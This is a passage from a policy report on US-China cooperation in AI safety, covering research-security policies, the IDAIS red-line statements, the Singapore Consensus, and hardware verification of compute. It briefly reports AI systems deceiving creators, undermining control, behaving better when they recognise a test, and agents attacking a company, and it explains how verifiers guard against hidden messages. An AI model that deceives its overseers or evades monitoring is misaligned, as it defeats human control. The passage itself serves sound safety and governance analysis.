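The Justice Department extended the scrutiny to universities in November 2018, when Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative against economic espionage. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) quotes the department as saying that around 60% of all trade secret theft cases had at least some connection to China. The figure is a reason for concern, but it covers companies as well as universities, and "some connection" can mean much less than theft on behalf of the Chinese state.

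The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, had begun its own investigations a few months earlier. It mainly looked for scientists who had failed to disclose foreign funding. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their grants or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation. A funder can reasonably require disclosure, because it can't judge a conflict of interest it doesn't know about.

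Supporters of tighter rules also worry about open research. A select committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2024 that partnerships with federally funded researchers had advanced Chinese work on hypersonic and nuclear weapons, AI and semiconductors, according to The Washington Times (2024). Stopping joint work would not keep published results from China, since anyone can read them, but it could limit the practical know-how that people gain by working together. Hecker thought Chinese weapons scientists valued such know-how more than particular secrets.

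Critics doubt that the China Initiative uncovered much theft. Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*, found very little evidence that scientists had passed trade secrets to China. Thorp edits the *Science* journals, and the investigations affected their authors and readers. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022, saying that it had created a perception of bias against people with ties to China, but continued to prosecute espionage. It is difficult to know how many leaks the initiative deterred, because there is no record of thefts that did not happen.

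### Measured effects on scientists

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the NIH investigations began, the scientists with Chinese ties published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers than the change in the other group's output would predict, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%.

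The scientists with Chinese ties were more productive and far more cited than the other group from the start, but Jia and colleagues got much the same result after adjusting for this. COVID-19 could also have harmed work with China, but the decline began in 2019, and it was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on Chinese partners. Jia and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of the NIH investigations from that of the China Initiative, which started in the same year. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they were less willing to begin new projects with China, so the long-term loss may be larger.

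Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?*, find that the China Initiative also harmed Chinese science, lowering the average quality of Chinese researchers' papers and of their co-authors. *Changes in co-publication patterns* reports a drop in joint papers and in the number of authors with posts in both countries. It attributes most of the drop to fewer Chinese and Chinese-American scholars working with partners in China, but calls for more study.

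Research security policies have reduced contact with Chinese researchers, but the drop in joint papers since 2019 is not evidence that they have reduced theft. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, presents the drop as a sign that the policies are working. Chinese researchers have meanwhile built closer ties with countries such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

The rules also made some scientists less willing to stay in the United States. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire*. They found that 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. They acknowledge that their sample may be biased, and frightened scientists may well have been more likely to respond. Many who think about leaving may also never go,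 but departures of China-born scientists did rise by 75% after 2018, with two-thirds of them moving to China, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Departures were already increasing before then, so the initiative can't account for all of them.

American caution about scientific collaboration with China continued after the China Initiative ended. *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 7,154 scientists in the United States judged a research proposal that had passed peer review and involved no classified or export-controlled work. Of these scientists, 47.5% would have funded it without extra conditions when the foreign partner was in Germany, compared with 29.7% when the partner was in China. Among 1,249 American officials and policy specialists, the share fell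 further, from 68.2% to 27.6%.

Most of the doubters wanted safeguards, such as screening for military links, and only 4.5% of the scientists rejected the Chinese partnership outright. They were also more likely to require that work with China serve a global public good, such as health or climate research. Work on preventing AI accidents could plausibly meet that condition, but the experiment did not include it.

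### The narrower agreement of December 2024

The 1979 agreement came up for renewal in August 2023, in the middle of this dispute. The two governments extended it twice, by six months each time, while they negotiated, then let it lapse on 27 August 2024. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House select committee, urged the Biden administration not to renew it. On 13 December the two governments signed a new version in Beijing that runs for five years from the date of the lapse.

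The new version of the US-China science and technology agreement covers only basic research and excludes the development of critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). According to the South China Morning Post, it also adds rules on researchers' safety, settling disputes and equal access to data, and American agencies will review joint projects more closely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes an American official who gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what the agreement still covers. Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, also lists climate, oceanography, air quality and influenza data as permitted subjects, and AI, semiconductors and quantum computing as excluded.

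*Shifting tech landscape* (May 2026), published by the Chinese state news service ECNS, described the cooperation as narrower but continuing, mostly in public health, education, environmental research and technology governance. China's own priorities have also changed. Its 2016–2020 five-year plan included a separate programme for international scientific cooperation, but its 2026–2030 plan has no separate section on the subject. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, cautions that the omission does not mean cooperation has become unimportant to Beijing.

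The agreement is therefore of little use for official work on AI safety. The State Department says only that the agreement does not support the *development* of critical technologies, which might leave room for research on preventing accidents. But safety research is hard to separate from capability research, so American reviewers would have good reason to be cautious. A joint government project on misaligned systems would probably need its own agreement, though university researchers can keep writing AI papers together without one.

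## Meetings and joint papers of Chinese and Western AI researchers

Chinese and Western AI researchers can meet and write papers together without an agreement between their governments. Their best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where scientists agree on a public statement and present it to officials. Like the Pugwash conferences, the dialogues depend on personal contact and on participants whom leaders might listen to. The dialogues produced five statements between October 2023 and April 2026. The demands in these statements generally became more specific, but it is much harder to show that they changed what any laboratory or ministry did.

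### How the dialogues work

Four senior computer scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell in Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the American research group FAR.AI, runs the meetings with local partners. Its partner in Beijing was the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute that also develops models.

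At the Beijing round in March 2024, the scientists spent the first day discussing their research and possible rules for AI, and ended it with an agreed text, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). On the second day they presented the text to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. At the London round in April 2026, participants drafted and signed their statement over three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Outsiders generally see only the finished text, so they can't tell which demands some participants wanted and others refused.

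The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* grew from 19 names in 2023 to 32 in 2025. Most signatories are academics, but some are closer to government. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three of the first four statements. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, signed in 2025.

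### From principles to tests

The first round took place on 31 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The statement, quoted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, called for red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have, but did not specify what they were. Governments would need to be able to shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. Developers would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross one.

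The Beijing round defined them. It called for a ban on developing AI systems that can:

- copy or improve themselves autonomously
- seek power
- deceive their creators
- help people to build weapons of mass destruction
- conduct cyberattacks

Some of these red lines are easier to test than others. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* quotes the rule that no system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A developer can test part of this rule by giving an agent access to a spare server in a closed environment and checking whether it copies itself there. The rule against actions that "unduly increase" a system's power is much harder to apply, because two honest testers could disagree about what is undue.

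In Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed that developers demonstrate to authorities in their own country that their systems do not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. Under their proposal, countries could close their markets to developers that failed to comply with global standards. Their statement, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, also called for incident reporting, emergency plans and research on how states could verify these demonstrations.

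The Shanghai statement of July 2025 dealt mainly with deception. It claimed that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. It called for compulsory safety evaluations, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and for monitoring before and after release. It also proposed red lines that others could verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards.

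The London statement is the most concrete about procedure. Its full text is in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a page from Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded. The statement proposes that governments and developers jointly set thresholds for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that reached a threshold would have to undergo testing, and its developer might have to delay its release. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" to make this binding because they no longer considered voluntary commitments enough. The statement does not set the thresholds itself.

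The London demands are also weaker than the Beijing ones on cyberattacks. In 2024 the scientists wanted to prohibit systems that can conduct them. By 2026 they described frontier models that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and asked for such models to be tested, delayed and restricted to verified users. On a plain reading, developers had crossed one of the Beijing red lines and the scientists had adjusted their demands to fit. This may well have been realistic, but it suggests that the original red line had not restrained developers.

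In London, the focus also shifted away from misaligned systems, to criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who might use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Loss of control over AI was mentioned mainly as a future danger. The Hugging Face attack followed less than three months later. Testing before release would not have prevented it, because it happened during testing. The earlier demand from Ditchley Park, that developers also satisfy regulators during training, comes closer to covering such a case.

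### The route into policy

Each round gave the scientists a chance to speak to people with power, and the organisers tend to describe the results favourably. They report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but the officials' own assessment is not public, and it is easy to express enthusiasm when meeting famous visitors. IDAIS's summaries of the first four rounds don't mention any law, regulation or company rule that resulted from them.

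More is known about the Shanghai round, which took place just before the World AI Conference, a yearly event strongly backed by the Chinese government. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the statement, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, is a Beijing organisation whose founder also signed, so it has an interest in presenting the visit as important. The *Special Edition* also notes that the conference issued a plan for global AI governance with detailed safety proposals, but that it was not yet clear how China would carry out the plan.

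The same newsletter gives a reason to doubt that the dialogues were decisive. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the conference that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. He is not on any of the four signatory lists up to 2025. Chinese leaders therefore had an adviser who may have come to this concern without the dialogues, much as Soviet leaders could have learned the case against missile defence from American negotiators.

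Chinese officials now often describe AI in language similar to the scientists'. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American group that wants to stop the race to more powerful AI, collects examples, including a call for people to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". The chair of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference said in a July 2026 statement that AI should always remain "under human control". Such phrases are common in discussions of AI, so their use doesn't show where officials got them, and none of them commits a Chinese laboratory to a particular test.

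The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues more modestly that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems, although they take different forms in each. Its study examines China's AI safety association, a network that represents the country in international discussions. The dialogues may well have helped these ideas spread, along with published papers, students returning from abroad and summits between governments.

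The dialogues' influence on other scientists and campaigners is easier to see. The Venice statement builds explicitly on the Beijing red lines. A public appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asks governments for "clear and verifiable red lines" in terms close to those of the Shanghai statement. So the dialogues have probably helped give researchers in China and the West a common vocabulary, which is useful if governments later decide to negotiate.

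### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is an agreed list of research problems, drawn up by a larger group than took part in the dialogues. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it in Singapore on 26 April 2025. A committee of eight wrote a draft from existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and revised it several times after comments from participants (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). Six of the eight had signed an IDAIS statement.

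The 2025 text divides safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers attempts to measure how likely and how severe a harm is, including the chance that people lose control of a system. Development means specifying what a system should do, building it to do that and checking the result. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could belong to development or to control, depending on whether one counts it as part of the system.

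Tegmark and colleagues argue that rivals have an interest in sharing some of this work. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which exchange safety information although they compete. The comparison is reasonable for findings about accidents, but aircraft makers work under authorities that can ground their planes, and AI developers have no comparable common authority.

A second meeting in May 2026 brought together participants from 13 countries, and in July its organisers published a new version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It added a fourth area, societal resilience, because misuse and malfunctions had become more common despite efforts to prevent them. Five of the 14 members of the steering committee work at Chinese institutions, and one of the three lead writers is from Concordia AI.

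Several of the new priorities concern misaligned systems. Models can increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and they may behave better during the test than afterwards, so researchers need tests that work even when the model recognises them. Developers also use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, so they need ways to check the supervising systems. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. For example, an agent should have access only to what its task requires, and people should be able to interrupt it.

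Agreement on research does not ensure that anyone uses the results. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that many recent incidents "have been preventable with existing methods". They think better techniques will not help enough unless developers have stronger reasons to adopt them. The consensus can help a funder decide which research to pay for, but it cannot give developers those reasons.

### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

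The International AI Safety Report summarises what scientists know about the risks of general-purpose AI and how to reduce them, but does not recommend policies. Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for it, and Bengio chairs it. Unlike the IDAIS statements, it has to record disagreement, and the 96 experts behind the first edition say they still disagree on major questions.

China and the United States both officially took part in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 (Bengio, 2025). Its advisory panel had members from 30 countries. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States nominated Saif Khan, an official in its Commerce Department.

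*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, still had a Chinese nominee on its panel, but the United States had left. Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the report. It was the only country to withdraw, and the panel still includes all 29 others. The practical loss may be small, because the panel gives only technical feedback and the writing team has full control of the text. But American officials would find it harder to dismiss a report that their government had helped to produce.

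The lists of participants show who took part in each effort:

| | Chinese state institutions | US federal government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, January 2025 | Nominee from the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nominee from the Commerce Department | Reviewers from Zhipu and from American companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences | None listed | Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; no large Chinese AI company |
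| Safety Report, February 2026 | Government nominee | None | Reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; no Chinese company |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Staff of CAICT | None listed | Staff of the same three American developers, and of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei |

American companies thus remained involved when their government did not. The range of Chinese participants widened in Singapore, where academics were joined by employees of companies that build widely used models. But contributors there speak for themselves rather than for their employers, so a ByteDance employee's name on the list does not commit ByteDance.

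The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks from the most advanced systems, partly to complement the panel's broader work. The panel's first report informed a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes this as the first meeting of all UN members specifically on AI governance.

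The UN process reaches many more countries than the dialogues, but misaligned systems are not most governments' main concern. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first in the consultations before the meeting, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. The panel could become a place where Chinese and Western scientists assess evidence together for all UN members. It has produced only one report, so it is too early to say whether the Chinese or US government will pay attention to its work.

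### Joint papers

Writing a paper together takes closer collaboration than signing a statement. Bucknall and colleagues counted AI safety papers by researchers at American institutions and recorded where their foreign co-authors worked. China overtook Britain as the largest foreign partner in 2017 and remained so through 2022, the last year in the count, though most of the papers had no foreign author.

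The figures count a paper with authors in the United States, China and Britain once for China and once for Britain, so adding up the countries' shares would exaggerate how much work is international. They classify authors by where they work rather than where they come from, so a Chinese student at Stanford appears as American. They also end before the Hugging Face attack, the Singapore meetings and the narrower science agreement of December 2024, and joint work may have become more or less common since then.

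The figures show that many researchers in the two countries were able and willing to work together on safety. They don't show which side contributed the main idea, or whether the subject was misaligned systems or something less contentious, such as making image recognition more reliable. They also don't show whether a developer used the results, and one widely adopted method for detecting deception would matter more than a hundred papers that nobody applied. Two of the paper's authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, but their interest in cooperation would not easily distort a count of papers.

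Researchers also cooperate on longer reports. The newest is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who had both signed IDAIS statements, led the work. Most of the contributing organisations are Chinese, including Alibaba Cloud and the country's large telecommunications companies. The report therefore shows Western readers what Chinese industry will publicly support, but it is weaker evidence of a balanced exchange.

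### Are the right people in the room?

Critics can fairly object that the participants were convinced before they arrived. Six people signed all four IDAIS statements up to 2025, and two of them run FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum. In July 2023, three months before the first dialogue, Zeng had warned the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction. A statement written by scientists who already agree may change nobody's mind. Pugwash seems to have helped change at least one senior Soviet participant's mind about missile defence, but no similar change is on record for the AI dialogues.

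People who agree about a danger can still disagree about what to do, and moving from undefined red lines to thresholds and legal duties took some negotiation. Through the dialogues, officials in each country also see that respected scientists in the other share the concern. This could weaken the claim that the other side will never be cautious, if the officials believe the scientists have some influence at home.

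A more serious objection is that the participants do not run the laboratories, though the Chinese side has come closer to answering it. The chief executive of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, and a co-founder of the AI company StepFun signed in Shanghai. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, is the only signatory from a leading American developer on the first four lists. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba or DeepSeek appears on them.

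Supporters can reply that scientists influence companies indirectly, by training their staff and writing the tests they use. The Singapore meetings also reach more of the relevant developers. But the people who decide how much computing power to devote to safety, or whether to delay a release, have mostly been absent from both sets of meetings. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its own agents attacked another company. The accident seems to have influenced the company more than any statement did, though this doesn't show that the meetings were useless.

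The last objection is that Chinese participants may not be free to say what they think. Many work at state institutions, and openly disputing official policy could harm their careers. These constraints are most likely to show in what a statement leaves out. The London text, for instance, deals only with attackers who act without a government's authority and omits cyberattacks by states. This may reflect Chinese caution, but Western participants may also have wanted to avoid the subject, since blaming each other's governments would have ended the discussion. Employees of American companies also face limits because they can't reveal confidential work.

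As with the Soviet scientists, closeness to the state also makes the Chinese participants more useful as messengers. Technical work depends less on the participants' sincerity, as the seismic stations in Kazakhstan showed. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University, wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to decide together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require before a release. They would also work out how outsiders could check that evidence without seeing a model's weights or trade secrets. Dong accepts that politics would still affect where the red lines go and whose data the tests use, but a tester in California can run a test published by researchers in Beijing and see whether it works.

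## Which safety research rivals can share

Whether rivals should work together on AI safety depends a good deal on the project. Chinese and American developers could agree on how to report accidents without revealing secrets to each other, but they could hardly debug each other's newest models without doing so. Governments already tell researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and to ask about military links. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues argued that few of these rules address the risks of a particular technology, and they proposed four such risks to consider for AI safety research. All 22 work at Western universities, think tanks and research groups, so their list may miss some of Beijing's concerns.

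### Four risks of working with a rival

Joint safety research could make AI systems more capable everywhere. A country might object even if both sides gained equally, either because it wanted the gain for itself or because more capable systems are more dangerous whoever runs them. That danger could also be a reason not to do the research alone.

The work could also give a rival a differential advantage, meaning a gain that helps one side more than the other. The country that leads in AI has the most to lose, because its partner may make better use of the results or learn from the people and computers the project gives it access to.

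Some projects would expose secrets unrelated to AI. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know where that infrastructure is weak, and few governments would share that information with a rival.

Finally, a partner could use cooperation to do harm. It could hide a backdoor, a secret means of entering or controlling a system, in software that both sides use. It could also use shared computers for work the other side never agreed to.

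Gains in capability depend mainly on what researchers discover, while the risk of leaks and sabotage depends more on how closely they work together. Two teams can limit leaks by meeting only to compare published results, but this doesn't reduce the capability gained from a powerful training method.

### Safety methods that make models more capable

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes how safety work can have capability externalities, meaning that it unintentionally makes AI systems more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback as their example.

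A language model trained only to predict text may answer a question with more questions or help someone commit a crime. To change this, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the original model until its answers score well with the second model. People tend to prefer answers that are harmless and polite, but also answers that are relevant and follow the instructions. The same process rewards all of these qualities, so a developer who explains it to a rival can't hold back the part that makes the model more useful.

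Other safety goals have the same difficulty. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* gives truthfulness as an example, since a model that makes fewer false statements is also a better product. It recommends that researchers report a method's effect on general ability alongside its effect on safety, and try to improve safety relative to general ability. By this standard, a method that raises a safety score by six points and leaves general ability unchanged is better than one that raises both by ten.

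*Safetywashing* (2024) recommends that people who design safety tests report how closely scores track general capability. If more capable models nearly always do better on a test, a higher score may show little beyond general progress, and rivals who shared methods for raising it would mostly be sharing ways to make models more capable. The paper also recommends that designers look for safety properties that do not rise with general ability, and check again as training techniques change.

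### Ratings for four research areas

Bucknall and colleagues applied their four risks to four areas in which people have already proposed or begun international cooperation. Their ratings are:

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Gives a rival an advantage | Exposes other sensitive information | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
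| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking that another party's claim about its AI systems, chips or conduct is true. It is unlikely to advance a rival's AI capabilities because it confirms existing claims rather than building anything. The parties can also limit the checks to facts they are willing to reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, is an exception because it might reveal properties that the developers did not know about. However, current methods are far from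 able to handle a language model.

The other two ratings for verification are a little higher because checks can be intrusive. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also see how the owner protects it. A partner who helps design the checking device could add a backdoor that makes cheating look like compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

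Protocols and best practices get the lowest rating on every risk because they record what all the parties already know. They include safety frameworks (a developer's written rules on dangerous capabilities) and standards for protecting a model's weights. Two countries can agree on what a secure facility must withstand without revealing how they protect their own facilities.

The rating for harm may be too generous, because it accounts for sabotage better than for commercial advantage. Bucknall and colleagues mention that Chinese officials have used international telecoms standards, developed largely by Chinese companies, against foreign firms in China, although they consider such misuse exceptional. Dong argues that American terms such as "frontier threshold" have also become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and justify export controls. A government could reasonably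 refuse a common protocol on these grounds even if it contained no secrets.

Infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that safety researchers use, is risky to share because it has so many uses. A computing cluster that two countries built for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, and a partner could tamper with the cluster. But each side could more easily notice what the other was doing on a shared machine. Software for running tests is much less sensitive than the cluster.

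Evaluations rate as riskier to share than verification because, although they only measure a system, the methods behind them can help developers improve one. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they use special techniques to draw it out. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for.

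Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the less challenging areas for rivals, but they don't advise against the other two. They call the ratings preliminary and did not set out to study the benefits of each area. The table therefore can't show which projects are worth doing, because a project could rate well without being useful. Casper and Mindermann cite the paper for the view that research on managing AI's risks is often "an area of mutual interest", and add that sharing much of what researchers learn has "little to no competitive cost". The ratings support this fairly well for protocols but don't establish it for safety research in general.

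### Measuring computing power and testing for weapons knowledge

Two possible projects show how the four risks work in practice. In one, Chinese and American engineers develop a method for attesting how much computing power a training run used, with evidence the other side can check. In the other, they jointly test a model's knowledge of how to make biological weapons.

The amount of computing in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed, how fully the developer used them and for how long. Suppose that 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of full speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

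10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

Someone who confirms these numbers learns the size of the training run, but nothing about its data or method. The project therefore barely advances capabilities, and knowing how to take the measurement does not help a rival build a better model.

The measurement's result is more sensitive than its method. The race models suggest that learning how close a rival is can make a country less careful. Engineers could reduce this risk by having the check report only whether the run stayed below an agreed limit. They could limit other leaks by measuring from outside the chips, so that neither side has to explain its hardware. A hidden backdoor remains possible, but many independent experts could inspect an open design.

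The same four risks are harder to manage in the biological project. Specialists might question the model about growing a dangerous virus, or run an uplift study, which compares how far people get with and without a model's help. The techniques that draw out the model's best answers could help the partner with weaker methods, even though neither exercise makes the model more capable.

The larger problem is that the specialists need expert knowledge of how to make a weapon to write good questions and mark the answers. Their choice of questions may also reveal which threats their government takes most seriously. Joint testing would also give a rival access to the model, possibly with its safeguards switched off. Bucknall and colleagues think the rival would be unlikely to do harm completely unnoticed, but the owner of an unreleased model may not want to take that risk.

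The computing project is easier to share because the engineers can leave out the secrets and still get a useful measurement. In the biological project, the test itself consists of sensitive knowledge. As a partial solution, each country could test its own models and share only general procedures, or both could use a secure computing environment that keeps the test questions private. Bucknall and colleagues report that early demonstrations of such environments exist.

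The biological test might still be the more valuable project. Casper and Mindermann report that models have outperformed experts with doctorates on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that users can consistently get around the safeguards on such models. The ratings don't reflect this because they cover only the risks of cooperating, not of failing to cooperate.

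### What checking a claim would require

Verification researchers call the party making a claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims a prover might make. One is that certain chips only run finished models and do not train new ones. Another is that the model a company uses for its own research is the same one that passed a given set of tests. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in the field's success.

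The goals in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) include locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that reported test results are authentic. Most proposals concentrate on chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats verification as a form of accounting, in which the party being checked has to show that permitted activities explain all its large-scale use of computing power. It argues that this would be less intrusive than accounting for other resources, such as algorithms.

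To make the accounts complete, a verifier would have to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor those in known data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for this. They expect tracking new chips to be feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. They also think inspectors could control a known data centre, if necessary by cutting off its power.

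Hidden chips are the weak point in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but the data centres it had identified held only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, using public sources, so a determined government could find more. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips, verifiers will have to find smaller data centres.

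This assessment covers only technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles. It also leaves out consumer chips, which might prove useful for training.

### Checking a data centre without seeing its secrets

A verifier in a known data centre has to check the prover's work without learning its trade secrets. Lawfare describes the general principle, in which one side runs an agreed program on its private data, shows the other only the result, and can prove that the result is genuine.

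Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply this idea to a whole data centre. Their proposal works roughly as follows:

1. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world turn the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but does not reveal what the data are.
2. The verifier keeps the hashes, and the prover keeps the original data.
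3. The verifier later picks some hashes and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them.
4. The prover sends the data to a separate, closed group of computers, which reruns the work and checks that the results match.

The verifier can check a random sample instead of every record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is *1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*. However many records there are in total, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance if one record in a thousand is false, but only about 0.3% if one in a million is. Random checks are good at finding frequent cheating but could easily miss a single serious violation.

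The two sides also have to trust the device, which is difficult if one of them built it. The verifier might fear that the prover was hiding messages in the timing of the traffic or in unused parts of each data packet. To prevent this, the device would smooth out the timing and fill the unused parts with random numbers that both sides generated together. The prover might fear that the device was leaking secrets, so an optical splitter would let the prover read everything sent to the verifier. Neither side would then need to rely on a processor that the other could have tampered with.

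Cankaya and colleagues leave several problems for others to solve. Someone still has to guard the building against hidden transmitters and look for data centres that the prover never declared. Rerunning the work is also difficult, because an AI model can give slightly different results from the same input. Devices at the edge of a data centre mainly stop the results of secret work from getting out and do not directly prevent the work, so a developer could still train a forbidden model inside.

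### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Parts of this technology are already on the market. Nvidia's H100 chip has a secret key built in at the factory, checks its own basic software when it starts and can report its state to a remote computer. But companies designed these features to protect customers who share a cloud service, not to stop a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the gap between these two kinds of protection as substantial but narrowing. It also discusses a scheme in which several parties would have to approve a training run cryptographically before it could start, but nobody has built a prototype.

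Cloud companies offer another component, the trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it is running. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon sell versions, but not through the services that give customers the most direct access to ready-made AI models. Customers of those services can't yet verify in this way which model produced an answer.

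A simpler tool could check where a chip is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes measuring how long the chip takes to respond to a trusted server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within a millisecond can be at most about 150 kilometres from the server. The paper proposes the method for enforcing export rules, but suggests it could also be a trial for checking later agreements on AI.

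Engineers have begun to test more complete systems. Amodo is building a pilot that records the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes some of the work. A start-up called Lucid Computing runs a similar testbed on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo's account describes both projects but includes no independent results from either. Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that participants in a two-day workshop in Berkeley had mostly agreed on a minimum design, which would add devices to existing data centres and use a separate cluster for the checking.

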